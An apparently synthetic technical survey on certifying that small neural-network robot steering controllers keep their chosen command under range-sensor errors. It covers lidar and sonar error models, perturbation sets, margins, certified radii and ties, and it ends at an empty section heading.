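# Certified robustness of neural network controllers that choose steering commands from range-sensor readings

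## Controllers that pick a steering command from distance readings

A neural network has certified robustness when there is a mathematical proof that input errors up to a stated size cannot change its decision. A common type of mobile robot measures the distance to its surroundings in several directions, feeds those distances to a small network, and carries out the command the network ranks first, such as forward, left or right. Certified robustness matters for these robots because distance measurements always contain some error, and close to an obstacle an error of a few centimetres could change the command from left to forward.

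### What the sensors return

A robot that tracks its position only by counting wheel turns eventually gets lost, because wheels slip. In *Robot Navigation*, Millán gives this as the reason mobile robots also need sensors that face outward, and lists lasers, ultrasound and infrared as the kinds that return distances. A lidar sends out a laser beam and calculates distance from the light that returns. A sonar, or ultrasonic sensor (the terms are nearly interchangeable for ground robots), emits a pulse of sound too high to hear and times the echo, which takes about six milliseconds from a wall one metre away.

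For each direction, the controller receives a range reading, which is the distance in metres to the nearest surface as measured by the sensor. All the readings from one time step form a scan, a vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The scan doesn't include what each surface is or how reliable each reading is. Range readings also have a maximum value. *Pioneer-1 Mobile Robot Data* (Schmill and Cohen, 1999), for example, lists 5201.0 as the maximum distance its sonars report. On many sensors, a reading at the maximum can mean either open floor or an echo that never came back.

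Designers usually discard most of the readings. *Virtual-to-real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tai, Paolo and Liu, 2017) uses a laser scanner that covers 270° in steps of 0.33°, or roughly 800 readings per sweep, and gives the network ten of them. That network outputs continuous commands, so it falls outside the class of controllers covered here, but the reduction in readings is typical. *Curiosity-driven Exploration for Mapless Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhelo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) keeps 72 readings and gives the network three actions: move 6 cm straight ahead, turn 8° left or turn 8° right.

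### From a scan to a command

The controller is a trained network with a few layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant to each, and, except in the last layer, replaces every negative result by zero. That last operation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v). With two hidden layers the whole computation is

h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂)
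z = W₃h₂ + b₃

where training has fixed the weights W and the constants b. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, give a toy case with a single hidden layer: inputs of 2 and 3 produce weighted sums of 20 and −7, the ReLU step turns these into 20 and 0, and the final weighted sum is 40.

A steering network has one output per action, so z is a short list of scores, and the robot carries out the action with the highest one. The winner's score minus the best of the others is the margin. Some networks, including the one Zhelo and colleagues trained, pass the scores through a softmax function, which converts them into probabilities that add up to one. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the top action stays the same. (A robot that drew its action at random from those probabilities would be another matter, since even a noise-free scan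 could then produce different commands.)

The network is nonlinear, but as long as no ReLU unit switches between zero and positive, every score is a linear function of the scan plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into many flat-sided regions, with each score following a single such formula within a region. Many of the methods for proving properties of these networks use this structure.

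The weights come from training, mainly by imitation or reinforcement learning. In imitation, the network learns to reproduce the commands of an existing driver, which may be a person or another program. *Learning from Innate Behaviors* is an early example, in which a network learned to avoid obstacles from examples produced by a hand-written program that drove the robot and treated obstacles as repelling forces. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions without a driver to copy, usually in simulation, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to increase a numerical reward.

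### The wall follower

A widely reused public dataset for imitation learning comes from the SCITOS G5, a robot with 24 ultrasound sensors spaced 15° apart around its waist. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Wall-Following Robot Navigation Data* (2010), the robot followed the walls of a room clockwise for four rounds and recorded nine scans a second. The resulting 5,456 rows cover about ten minutes of driving, and each row contains the 24 readings and one of four commands.

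The dataset also comes in two reduced versions. Each row of one gives the smallest sensor reading in each of four 60° arcs, at the front, left, right and back of the robot. The other keeps only the front and left readings.

No human chose the commands. Ghandi and Mokhtari (2022), in *Automatic Control and Guidance of Mobile Robot using Machine Learning Methods*, set out the rule that generated them, which looks only at the front and left distances:

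| Front distance | Left distance | Command | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 m | 0.55 to 0.9 m | Move-Forward | 2,205 |
| above 0.9 m | below 0.55 m | Slight-Right-Turn | 826 |
| below 0.9 m | any | Sharp-Right-Turn | 2,097 |
| above 0.9 m | above 0.9 m | Slight-Left-Turn | 328 |

Anyone can therefore work out the right command for any scan, which is not possible with most learned controllers. The task is easy on the reduced versions. Ghandi and Mokhtari separated all four commands without error by fitting rectangles to the data, and *A Comparative Study on Machine Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports 100% accuracy for a decision tree using only the front and left readings. The raw 24 readings are harder, probably because the model has to learn that only the smallest reading in each arc matters. The rectangle method correctly identified 1,628 of the 2,097 sharp right turns from the raw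 readings.

The people who recorded the data wanted to show that a purely linear network cannot perform this simple-looking task, and the two-reading version shows why. If each command's score were a weighted sum of the front and left distances plus a constant, the scores of Sharp-Right-Turn and Move-Forward would have to be equal along the line where the two commands meet, at a front distance of 0.9 m. The difference between their scores could therefore depend only on the front distance. The same is true of Sharp-Right-Turn and Slight-Left-Turn. Subtracting one difference from the other shows that the difference between Move-Forward and Slight-Left-Turn could also depend only on the front distance. But the rule separates those two commands at a *left* distance of 0.9 m, so weighted sums cannot reproduce it. Adding a hidden layer removes this limitation.

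Freire, Barreto and colleagues (2009), in *Short-term memory mechanisms in neural network learning of robot navigation tasks*, trained four kinds of network in a simulator and ran them on the real robot. The multilayer network performed best when the input was only the current scan. Even a linear network could do the task when it had some memory of earlier readings. Memory complicates any robustness claim because errors in past scans then also affect the present command.

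### The TurtleBot3 controller

Amir and colleagues trained a small research robot, the TurtleBot3, to reach a target without a map. Its lidar covers 360° and has a range of 3.5 m, but the controller uses only seven directions, 30° apart across the front half-circle, with a maximum range of one metre. Two more inputs give the angle and distance to the target. A network with two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units each maps these nine inputs to three scores, for FORWARD, LEFT and RIGHT. LEFT and RIGHT each turn the robot 30° on the spot.

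The network has only 483 weights and constants. An earlier design for the same task had 64 units per layer and five actions. Amir and colleagues deliberately reduced both numbers. They found that the robot did about as well, and verification software could handle the smaller network much faster.

At a distance of one metre, neighbouring beams are about 52 cm apart, nearly three times the width of the robot, so a thin post can stand between them without changing any of the seven readings. Proofs about errors in the readings do not cover this case, because the readings are correct.

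Training used reinforcement learning. At each step the reward was

rₜ = 3(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) − 0.001

where dₜ is the distance to the target at step t, so the robot earned reward for getting closer and paid a small fee for every step it took. Reaching the target added 1 and a collision subtracted 1. Amir and colleagues ran three standard training algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO) and kept 780 networks, each with a success rate of at least 96% during training, although a verifier later found scans that would lead most of them into a collision.

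The choice of algorithm affects what the scores mean. DDQN trains the network to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, whereas Reinforce and PPO train it to produce scores that represent probabilities. A margin of 0.5 in one network therefore can't be compared with a margin of 0.5 in another. The networks can instead be compared by how many centimetres of sensor error each one tolerates before its command changes.

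### Why a discrete choice needs its own treatment

The TurtleBot3's motors accept any forward speed and any turning speed, so the designers chose to use a short list of actions. *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Automatic Curriculum Learning for Mapless Navigation* (2022) cites earlier work in which networks with discrete actions trained more efficiently than networks with continuous actions, but restricted the paths that the robot could take.

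When a controller outputs a continuous turning speed, a small error in the scan normally produces a small error in the speed, and one can ask how large the speed error gets. When the controller instead picks from a list of commands, most small scan errors don't change the command, but at some point one more millimetre of error switches it to a different one.

Under the wall follower's rule, a scan with 2 m of free space in front and the wall 0.70 m to the left gives Move-Forward, and the command stays the same as long as both distance errors are below 15 cm. If the wall ahead is at 0.92 m instead, an error of 1 cm is still harmless, but an error of 3 cm can put the front distance at 0.89 m, which makes the robot stop and turn sharply right. The tolerance has dropped from 15 cm to 2 cm, although both scans call for the same command. It is therefore natural to analyze robustness one scan at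 a time, since a single figure for the whole controller would hide this variation. A trained network adds a further difficulty, because its decision boundaries only approximate those of the rule and may deviate from them unexpectedly where training data was sparse.

Not every flip in the command is dangerous. A wall follower can turn 2 cm early without harm. If a TurtleBot3 switches from LEFT to RIGHT with free space on both sides, it may only take a longer route, but if it switches from LEFT to FORWARD with a box in front of it, it will hit the box. People therefore certify either that the command stays the same or only that it never becomes a forbidden one. The second guarantee is often easier to achieve and closer to what the robot's owner cares about.

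### Testing and certification

One way to check a controller is to add random noise to a scan many times and see whether the command ever changes. If 3,000 noisy copies all give the same command, a standard rule of thumb lets the tester be 95% confident that the chance of a change is below one in a thousand. But the SCITOS G5 robot recorded nine scans a second. If it made a decision on each one, a rate of one in a thousand would mean a changed command about every two minutes for as long as the robot faced that scene. The bound also applies only to the kind of noise the tester used.

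Testing the extreme cases does not prove that the command stays the same across the whole range of readings. With 24 readings, each at its lowest or highest value, there are almost 17 million combinations, and a ReLU network can give the same command for all of them but a different one somewhere in between.

A better search follows the network's gradient, nudging the readings in the direction that most quickly raises the wrong action's score. Amir and colleagues compared such a search with a verifier on their collision checks, which covered broad regions of possible scans rather than noise around a single scan. The gradient search found 1,421 violations and the verifier found 2,126. When a gradient search finds no violations, that does not prove that none exist.

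To certify a controller, one first fixes a set of scans, for example all those in which every reading is within 2 cm of the measured one. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) opens with almost exactly this situation, in which a lidar-guided robot has an obstacle straight ahead and no scan within the noise bound may lead it to choose "forward". A verifier then searches the set for a scan that violates the requirement. If it finds one, an engineer can replay that scan to reproduce the bug. If it proves that none exists, the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many scans in the set, including those nobody would have thought to test. The verifier may also leave the question open because it runs out of time or its approximations are too coarse to decide.

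The proof covers only the readings in the set. If the set allows only 2 cm of error but the real sensor sometimes drops a reading to zero, the robot may still crash even though the certificate is true. Marzari and colleagues also warn that a controller that is robust at every step can still steer the robot somewhere unsafe, because small errors compound over a long run.

These two limits largely determine the order of an engineer's work. The engineer first describes how the sensor's readings go wrong, because the set of scans chosen for the proof has to cover those errors. The next steps are to state exactly what must hold over that set and to compute the largest error, in centimetres, for which a proof succeeds. The engineer can then compare that number with the sensor's actual error. If the number is smaller, the remedy may be a different network, a better sensor or a safety check that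 runs alongside the controller. The last step is to ask what a guarantee about one decision implies for a drive made up of thousands of them.

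## Describing the sensor's errors

A perturbation set contains the scans that the sensor might have reported in place of the nominal scan, which is the scan an engineer wants to certify. The set has to cover the sensor's errors, but if it is too large, the proof can fail for a controller that would work well with the real sensor. Choosing the set is difficult because almost every range reading is off by some millimetres or centimetres, and occasionally one is off by metres.

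### Small errors on every reading

A lidar's readings scatter around an average even when the lidar and the wall in front of it are still. Mirdanies and Saputra (2017) measured this scatter in *Experimental review of distance sensors for indoor mapping* by placing a metal plate at every 10 cm from 0.1 m to 3 m. For the Hokuyo UTM-30LX, a popular laser scanner, the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.7 mm.

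The same readings were also 21.9 mm too long on average, with no clear trend over distance. Averaging many readings reduces jitter but does not remove a constant bias like this one. Such a bias can come from measuring from the wrong point. *Development and Validation of LiDAR Sensor Simulators Based on Parallel Raycasting* found an offset of 15.66 mm in another Hokuyo model and attributed it to mismatched origins. Bias also drifts with temperature. In *Characterization and calibration of multiple 2D laser scanners*, a Hokuyo URG-04LX needed about twenty minutes of running before its readings were acceptably stable, and the low-cost RPLidar A1 never became stable. Laboratory figures can fail to reflect this drift. For instance, the range tests in *On the Characterisation of the Time-of-Flight VL53L5CX Sensor by STMicroelectronics* (2026) ran only with the sensor above 52 °C, where the drift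 is negligible.

On some sensors the error grows with distance. The RPLidar that Mirdanies and Saputra tested works by triangulation, in which a camera beside the laser measures the angle at which the spot of light appears. That angle changes less as the surface moves away, so the same small error in the angle causes a larger error in the distance. The RPLidar's readings were about 8 cm too long at 1 m and 32 cm too long at 3 m. Ultrasonic sensors have an error proportional to distance because they multiply the echo time by an assumed speed of sound. The true speed rises with temperature, so a sensor set up for air at 20 °C reads nearly 2% short at 30 °C.

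One sensor can combine several of these errors. *Tiny LiDARs for Manipulator Self-Awareness* (2025) tested a miniature sensor that times returning light and found jitter with a standard deviation of 0.6% of the distance between 10 and 80 cm. The readings also needed a correction,

corrected distance = 0.963 × reading − 18.15 mm

so a reading of 500 mm meant a surface at about 463 mm. The datasheet does not mention this.

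Rounding hardly matters by comparison. According to ROBOTIS's *LDS-02*, one of the TurtleBot3's lidars reports distances in whole millimetres, so the rounding error is at most half a millimetre.

The direction of a beam can also be slightly off. The robot's original lidar has an angular resolution of 1° (ROBOTIS, *LDS-01*), so a reading that the controller treats as 30° to the left may come from half a degree to either side. An error of half a degree barely changes the distance to a wall that the beam hits head-on, but it changes the distance by about 5% when the beam hits the wall at 80° from the perpendicular. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) describes the same sensitivity to small heading errors for a lidar-steered racing car. At the edge of a box, half a degree can determine whether the beam hits the box or the wall well behind it. The laser spot also has some width,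 and when it falls partly on the box and partly on the wall, some lidars return a distance in between, where there is no surface.

### Readings that are wrong by metres

A lidar can detect a surface only if enough light comes back from it. Dark surfaces absorb much of the light. The *UST-10LX Specification*, for another Hokuyo scanner, gives a range of 10 m on white card but only 4 m on a surface that reflects 10% of the light. Shiny surfaces send the beam off in another direction, and Ivanov and colleagues found that a reflected ray looks as if no obstacle were there. Sunlight can overwhelm the returning signal. The TurtleBot3's earlier LDS-01 tolerates 10,000 lux and ROBOTIS's *LDS-03* lists 60,000 lux for the current model, while direct sun is around 100,000 lux.

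Many sensors report such a failure as a dropout, meaning a missing reading, a zero or the maximum range. Errors caused by glass are harder to notice. Mirdanies and Saputra put a 5 mm pane 10 to 50 cm from each sensor, with the metal plate 2 m away behind it. The RPLidar missed the glass at every distance and returned about 2.1 m, which looks like an ordinary reading. The Hokuyo missed the glass only at 10 cm, where the pane changed its reading of the plate from 20 mm too long to 54 mm too short.

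Ultrasonic sensors fail more often, because a smooth wall reflects sound like a mirror. Thrun, Burgard and Fox (2005), in *Probabilistic Robotics*, explain that when such a wall is tilted by more than half the opening angle of the sensor's cone, the echo can miss the sensor and the reading is far too long. At smaller tilts, the echo returns from the nearest point in the cone instead of the point straight ahead. With a cone 30° wide, a wall tilted by 15° and 1 m away along the axis gives a reading of 97 cm. A chair leg 1 m away can be about 26 cm to the side and still produce an echo.

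False short readings come mostly from crosstalk, in which one sensor picks up another's pulse. Sound is slow enough for this to be a problem on a robot with a ring of 24 ultrasonic sensors.

### The four-part beam model

Thrun and colleagues combined these errors into a single probability distribution for one reading. Write r for the reading, r* for the true distance and R for the sensor's maximum range. The model is a weighted average of four parts:

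p(r) = w_hit · p_hit(r) + w_short · p_short(r) + w_max · p_max(r) + w_rand · p_rand(r)

where the four weights add up to one and

p_hit(r) = η₁ · exp(−(r − r*)² / 2σ²) for 0 ≤ r ≤ R
p_short(r) = η₂ · λ · exp(−λr) for 0 ≤ r ≤ r*
p_max(r) = 1 if r = R, and 0 otherwise
p_rand(r) = 1/R for 0 ≤ r < R

Each part is zero outside its stated interval, and the constants η₁ and η₂ normalize the first two parts so that each integrates to one over its interval. The hit part describes ordinary jitter with standard deviation σ. The short part describes readings from objects in front of the expected surface, and it decreases with distance because near objects hide far ones. The maximum part is a spike at R for surfaces the sensor misses, and the random part covers the remaining readings with a uniform distribution over the whole range.

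An engineer can set the weights by eye or fit them to recorded readings whose true distances are known. The fitting procedure, expectation maximisation, calculates for each reading how likely each of the four parts is to have produced it, re-estimates the weights, σ and λ from those likelihoods, and repeats. About a dozen rounds are usually enough. Thrun and colleagues show 10,000 sonar and 10,000 laser readings from an office, all taken at a true distance of about 3 m. Most were close to 3 m, but the sonar quite often returned its 5 m maximum. De Laet, De Schutter and Bruyninckx (2008) later derived a beam model of this type from explicit assumptions, in which every parameter has a physical meaning.

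The model needs two changes before it can describe a perturbation set for a steering controller. It was designed to locate a robot on a map, so a short reading caused by a passing person counts as an error because that person is not on the map. For a controller that must avoid people, that reading is correct, so only crosstalk and similar false echoes belong in the set.

The random part is harder to handle because it gives every value between zero and R some probability. Any controller that ever changes its command would fail on a set containing every possible scan, so the engineer has to leave some scans out. A natural choice is to cover the hit part with a narrow interval around each reading and let a small number of readings take any value to account for the other parts.

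Thrun and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the readings in a scan to get the probability of the whole scan, which assumes that errors in the readings are independent. They concede that this assumption holds only in the ideal case. A pane of glass or a black cabinet usually spoils several neighbouring beams at once, so a scan can contain more bad readings than expected from the average failure rate.

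### Accuracy figures from makers and from measurements

In a sensor's datasheet, accuracy is how far a reading lies from the true distance, and precision, or repeatability, is how closely repeated readings agree. A sensor that always reads 3 cm too long has perfect precision but poor accuracy. A perturbation set drawn around the true distances has to cover both kinds of error.

In *Comparison and Evaluation of 2D and 3D Range Sensors*, Xu and Schwertfeger (2019) measured only precision. They pointed several scanners at a lacquered metal door in the dark, fitted a straight line to each set of readings and calculated the mean squared distance from that line. The table gives the square roots of their results for a door facing the sensor. It also includes Hokuyo's own figures for its low-cost URG-04LX-UG01.

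| Sensor | Figure | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDS-01 | ±15 mm below 0.5 m, then ±5% up to 3.5 m | Maker's accuracy limit, in mm, then as % of distance | ROBOTIS |
| LDS-01 | ±10 mm below 0.5 m, then ±3.5% | Maker's precision limit, in mm, then as % of distance | ROBOTIS |
| LDS-02 | ±10 mm up to 0.3 m, ±3% up to 6 m, ±5% up to 8 m | Maker's limit, in mm, then as % of distance | ROBOTIS |
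| LDS-03 | ±10 mm up to 1 m, then ±20 mm | Maker's accuracy limit, in mm | ROBOTIS |
| Hokuyo URG-04LX-UG01 | ±30 mm up to 1 m, then ±3% up to 4 m | Maker's accuracy limit, in mm, then as % of distance | Hokuyo |
| Hokuyo URG-04LX-UG01 | 3.7 mm at 2 m, 6.6 mm at 4 m | Measured scatter (comparable to a standard deviation), without bias | Xu and Schwertfeger |
| Hokuyo UST-10LX | ±40 mm | Maker's accuracy limit | *UST-10LX Specification* |
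| Hokuyo UST-10LX | below 30 mm | Maker's limit on the standard deviation | *UST-10LX Specification* |
| Hokuyo UST-10LX | 4 to 5 mm at 2 m and at 4 m | Measured scatter, without bias | Xu and Schwertfeger |
| Hokuyo UTM-30LX | ±30 mm up to 10 m | Maker's accuracy limit | Mirdanies and Saputra |
| Hokuyo UTM-30LX | +21.9 mm; 5.7 mm; +37 mm | Measured mean error; standard deviation; largest error | Mirdanies and Saputra |
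| RPLidar | below 0.5 mm or below 1% of distance | Maker's resolution, which is not accuracy | Mirdanies and Saputra |
| RPLidar | +80 mm at 1 m, +318 mm at 3 m | Measured mean error | Mirdanies and Saputra |
| Sonar | Mostly near 3 m, often the 5 m maximum | Readings at a true distance of about 3 m; no single error figure | Thrun and colleagues |

ROBOTIS replaced the TurtleBot3's LDS-01 range sensor with the LDS-02 in 2022 and moved to the LDS-03 in 2025. At 1 m, the LDS-01 may be off by 5 cm, the LDS-02 by 3 cm and the LDS-03 by 1 cm. Two TurtleBot3s with the same controller can therefore need quite different proofs, depending on which sensor each one has.

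Manufacturers' error limits also assume favourable conditions. The LDS-01's figures hold for white targets that reflect at least 80% of the light, according to its *HLS-LFCD2 LDS1.5 Specifications*, and Hokuyo's *URG-04LX-UG01 Specification* uses white paper as the standard object. Even then, errors may exceed the stated limit. The UTM-30LX's largest measured error was 37 mm, against a stated 30 mm. By contrast, the UST-10LX's readings scattered far less than its specification allows.

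Independent measurements don't always agree with each other either. The RPLidar error that Mirdanies and Saputra measured grows by about 9 cm per metre, whereas *3D Reconstruction & Assessment Framework based on affordable 2D Lidar* (2018) found that the relative error of its RPLidar levelled off at about 2%. The difference may come from the individual sensors or their calibration, so an engineer who wants a proof about a particular robot should measure that robot's sensor. More expensive sensors need measuring too, since *How Accurate Can 2D LiDAR Be?* (2025) lists errors of up to 20 mm and 25 mm for two industrial safety scanners, the Leuze RSL425 and the SICK microScan3.

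None of the lidar figures in the table gives the dropout rate. An accuracy study may remove dropouts before calculating the error. For example, the Hokuyo error curve in *Development and Validation of LiDAR Sensor Simulators Based on Parallel Raycasting* comes from data without the zero readings. A sensor with an excellent accuracy figure could therefore still lose one reading in fifty.

### Choosing a perturbation set

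The most common choice is the L-infinity box. Around a nominal scan x with n readings, it contains every scan x′ for which

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Marzari and colleagues use this set in their example of a lidar-guided robot. The set covers jitter, rounding and bias if ε is at least as large as their sum. Because each reading can vary independently, the set also contains combinations that a real sensor would almost never produce, such as every reading on the left being 3 cm too long and every reading on the right 3 cm too short.

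The right ε depends on where the nominal scan comes from. If a simulator calculated it from exact geometry, ε is the sensor's maximum error. If the robot recorded it, ε is twice that, because the recorded scan already contains errors and a second scan of the same scene could be off in the opposite direction.

Subtracting a known bias from the readings allows a smaller box. For the UTM-30LX, a box centred on the true distance needs an ε of 37 mm to contain all the errors that Mirdanies and Saputra recorded. Subtracting the average error of 21.9 mm from each reading reduces the required ε to 18 mm. This works only while the bias stays constant, so a sensor that is still warming up needs some allowance for drift.

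For a sensor whose error grows with distance, each reading can have its own limit:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ εᵢ, for example εᵢ = 0.015 m if xᵢ < 0.5 m, and εᵢ = 0.05 · xᵢ otherwise

These numbers are the LDS-01's accuracy limits. The TurtleBot3 controller described earlier cuts its readings off at 1 m, so a box with equal sides would need an ε of 5 cm to cover the 5% error at that distance. That would also allow 5 cm of error on an obstacle 20 cm away, where the sensor's limit is 1.5 cm and the robot has little room to spare. The cut-off also lets a verifier treat some inputs as fixed. If the true distance is 1.2 m, a 5% error leaves a reading of at least 1.14 m, which the controller still receives as 1 m.

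The L2 ball limits the combined error instead of each error separately:

(x′₁ − x₁)² + … + (x′ₙ − xₙ)² ≤ ρ²

The ball suits independent jitter because all readings are very unlikely to be at their worst at the same time. With 24 readings and a standard deviation of 5.7 mm, the combined error is typically about 2.8 cm, and a ball with ρ = 4 cm contains nearly every scan. The ball is a poor fit for a shared bias. If all 24 readings are 21.9 mm too long, the combined error is 10.7 cm, and a ball large enough to include that scan also allows a single reading to be off by 10.7 cm. In general, a box that limits each of n readings to an error of ε fits inside a ball only if ρ is at least ε√n, so ε and ρ are not interchangeable.

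These sets must be metres wide to cover the error from a dropout or a pane of glass. The engineer can instead allow up to k readings to take any value between zero and the maximum range, while the others stay within ε. This set is a collection of boxes, one for each choice of k readings, so a tool that handles boxes can check them one by one. With the TurtleBot3's seven readings there are 7 boxes for k = 1 and 21 for k = 2. With 24 readings there are 276 for k = 2 and 2,024 for k = 3. If the failures come from objects that spoil neighbouring beams, checking runs of adjacent readings may be enough. A full ring of 24 readings has only 24 runs of any given length below 24.

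Sometimes no controller can pass this test. Suppose a thin post stands in front of the TurtleBot3 and only the front beam hits it. If the set allows that reading to jump to the maximum, it contains the scan that the robot would receive without the post. A controller that drives forward on open floor must then also drive forward at the post, however well it was trained. Fixing this requires better sensing, such as more beams or a second type of sensor.

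Any processing between the sensor and the network also changes the set. One reduced version of the wall-following data keeps only the smallest reading in each 60° arc. If every raw reading is within 2 cm of its true value, the smallest reading is within 2 cm of the true minimum. But a single false short reading becomes the value for the whole arc, as does a dropout that the sensor reports as zero. A dropout reported as maximum range matters only if it affects the beam with the smallest reading, in which case the arc takes the next smallest.

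### Converting epsilon into centimetres

Programmers usually rescale the readings before they reach the network, so published values of ε often have no unit. If the program divides each reading by the maximum range R, then

ε in metres = R × ε on the network's input

An input ε of 0.01 therefore corresponds to 3.5 cm on the LDS-01, where R is 3.5 m, and 8 cm on the LDS-02, where R is 8 m. For a controller that caps readings at 1 m and divides them by 1 m, it corresponds to 1 cm. Scaling to the interval from −1 to 1 halves these distances, because the same range spans two units instead of one, so 0.01 on the LDS-01 becomes 1.75 cm.

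Another common method subtracts each input's average over the training data and divides by its standard deviation sᵢ. The conversion is then εᵢ = sᵢ × ε, so the allowed error in metres differs from beam to beam. If the standard deviation during training was 1.2 m for the front reading and 0.4 m for a side reading, an ε of 0.05 allows 6 cm of error at the front and 2 cm at the side. A box with equal sides in the network's normalized inputs therefore has unequal sides in metres, and a ball becomes an ellipsoid.

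An ε of 0.01 on every input also applies to the TurtleBot3's two target inputs. If the program gives the target's angle as a fraction of a full turn, that angle can change by up to 3.6° in either direction. A radius certified with all nine inputs free to vary still holds when only the seven range readings vary, but the controller may tolerate more lidar error than that radius indicates.

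## Stating what is guaranteed

Once an engineer has chosen a perturbation set, the next step is to state what must hold for every scan in it. The simplest requirement is that the controller picks the same action for all of them. Write F(x) for the action that the controller picks for scan x. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, call a network locally robust at x, for a given ε, if

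F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for any measure of the distance between two scans. For the L-infinity box, that distance is the largest change in any single reading.

### Margin and radius

Let z_a(x) be the score of action a. If a wins at the nominal scan x, the margin is

m(x) = z_a(x) − max z_b(x), taken over all b ≠ a

The true radius is the smallest error that can wipe out this lead:

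r(x) = the smallest ε for which some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has z_b(x′) ≥ z_a(x′) for some b ≠ a

The network is locally robust at x for every ε below r(x). The largest ε for which a proof method succeeds is its certified radius, which for most methods is smaller than r(x). A method is sound if it never certifies a false property, so a sound method's certified radius never exceeds r(x).

Suppose a controller receives a front distance f and a left distance l, in metres, and computes the scores FORWARD = 2f, LEFT = l and RIGHT = 0.3. At f = 0.7 and l = 0.5 the scores are 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3, so FORWARD wins by a margin of 0.9. If each reading can be off by up to ε, FORWARD can fall to 1.4 − 2ε and LEFT can rise to 0.5 + ε. These are equal at ε = 0.3, so the true radius is 30 cm. If a method can prove only 22 cm, the 8 cm gap is due to the method, not the controller. Multiplying all three scores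 by ten would raise the margin to 9 without changing the radius.

RIGHT would catch up with FORWARD only at an error of 55 cm. LEFT may already be ahead of both by then, in which case the tie between FORWARD and RIGHT isn't an actual switch. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) proves that such ties don't affect the calculation, provided that the scores are continuous and one action clearly wins at the nominal scan. On the straight line from the nominal scan to the irrelevant tie, the winner must already have lost its lead to the third action, so a real switch lies closer. It is therefore enough to compare the winner with each rival separately and take the smallest result.

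If the perturbation set has a different limit εᵢ for each reading, the radius becomes the factor by which one can multiply all the limits before the action changes. A factor above 1 means no perturbation in the set changes the action.

### Ties

At f = 0.4 and l = 0.8, FORWARD and LEFT both score 0.8. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, breaks such ties by choosing the lowest-numbered action. If FORWARD has the lower number, the robot still drives forward at the tie, but the slightest further error makes it turn left. It is safer to count the tie itself as a failure, as the definition of r(x) does. Bollig's logical formula for robustness also counts it as a failure, because it compares the full sets of top-scoring actions, and {FORWARD, LEFT} differs from {FORWARD}.

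Whether a tie counts as a counterexample depends on one symbol in the file that an engineer gives to a verifier. The file describes a counterexample, so to prove that action 0 always scores higher than action 1, the engineer asks for a scan where it doesn't. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample query in the field's standard query language with the condition Y0 <= Y1, which counts a tie as a counterexample. Replacing <= with < would exclude ties.

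Tied scores have caused at least one error in practice. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a flaw in the code that Leino and colleagues published. To find the strongest alternative to the top-scoring class, the code excluded every score equal to the top score. At an input exactly on the boundary, where both scores were zero, this also excluded the alternative, so the program certified the output as robust for every ε even though the true radius was zero.

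Rounding causes a related problem. Roy and colleagues note that verifiers often treat the network's numbers as exact, whereas the deployed network calculates with finite precision. If the proof shows that FORWARD scores only a billionth below the top command, rounding on the robot could give FORWARD the highest score. Requiring a score gap larger than the possible rounding error deals with both ties and rounding.

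### Why the radius cannot be positive everywhere

In a connected set of scans, a continuous path within the set joins any two scans. Suppose the controller chooses LEFT at the start of such a path and a different action at the end, and let x* be the point where the initial unbroken run of LEFT stops. Every box around x*, however small, contains a scan that gives LEFT and one that gives another action, so the true radius at x* is zero. Because the scores are continuous, LEFT's score at x* equals the highest score among the other actions. A scan 1 cm from x* has a radius of at most 1 cm, because a box of that radius reaches x*.

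A controller that uses two actions on a connected set always has scans that no method can certify. Leino and colleagues also prove that two scans with different actions can both be robust at ε only if they are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise the scan halfway between them would lie within ε of both and need both actions. This gives a quick check on a dataset before training. For example, the wall follower's rule assigns different commands to front distances of 0.92 m and 0.89 m, so no controller that gets both right can be certified at ε = 1.5 cm on both.

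The width of the regions limits how many scans can be certified. With plenty of room ahead, the same rule gives Move-Forward for left distances between 0.55 and 0.9 m, a band 35 cm wide. At ε = 2 cm, scans within 2 cm of either edge of the band cannot be certified. If the left distances are spread evenly over the band, this excludes 11% of these scans even for a perfect copy of the rule, and 29% at ε = 5 cm.

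A claim that a controller "is robust to 2 cm" therefore needs a list of scans behind it. For N test scans, the useful figure is

share(ε) = (number of scans with a certified radius of at least ε) / N

Plotting the share against ε shows the whole distribution of radii, which an average does not. An average of 10 cm could mean 10 cm on every scan, or 20 cm on half of them and zero on the rest. Leino and Fredrikson (2021) had this problem in *Relaxing Local Robustness* when they compared their results with earlier work on aircraft collision avoidance. The earlier work reported only an average radius, so they could not tell what fraction of inputs would pass at any fixed radius. The earlier work also left 16% of the inputs undecided after 12 hours each. Undecided scans should stay in N and count as uncertified.

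The choice of test scans matters just as much. If a robot spends most of a drive on open floor, a high share of its scans may be certified even if its controller is fragile near obstacles, so reports should give a separate figure for scans taken near obstacles.

Leino and colleagues avoid the boundary problem by letting the network abstain. They add an extra output that is selected wherever the network's choice cannot be shown to be robust, which leaves a gap between any two regions with different actions. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) similarly relaxes the requirement for inputs near a boundary, where the network's confidence is low. But a robot has to do something when its controller abstains. If it stops, the boundary between FORWARD and LEFT becomes two boundaries, one between each action and STOP, which is an improvement only where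 stopping is safe. The robot may also stay stopped if the scene doesn't change, because its next scan will look much like the last.

### When an unchanged action is the wrong requirement

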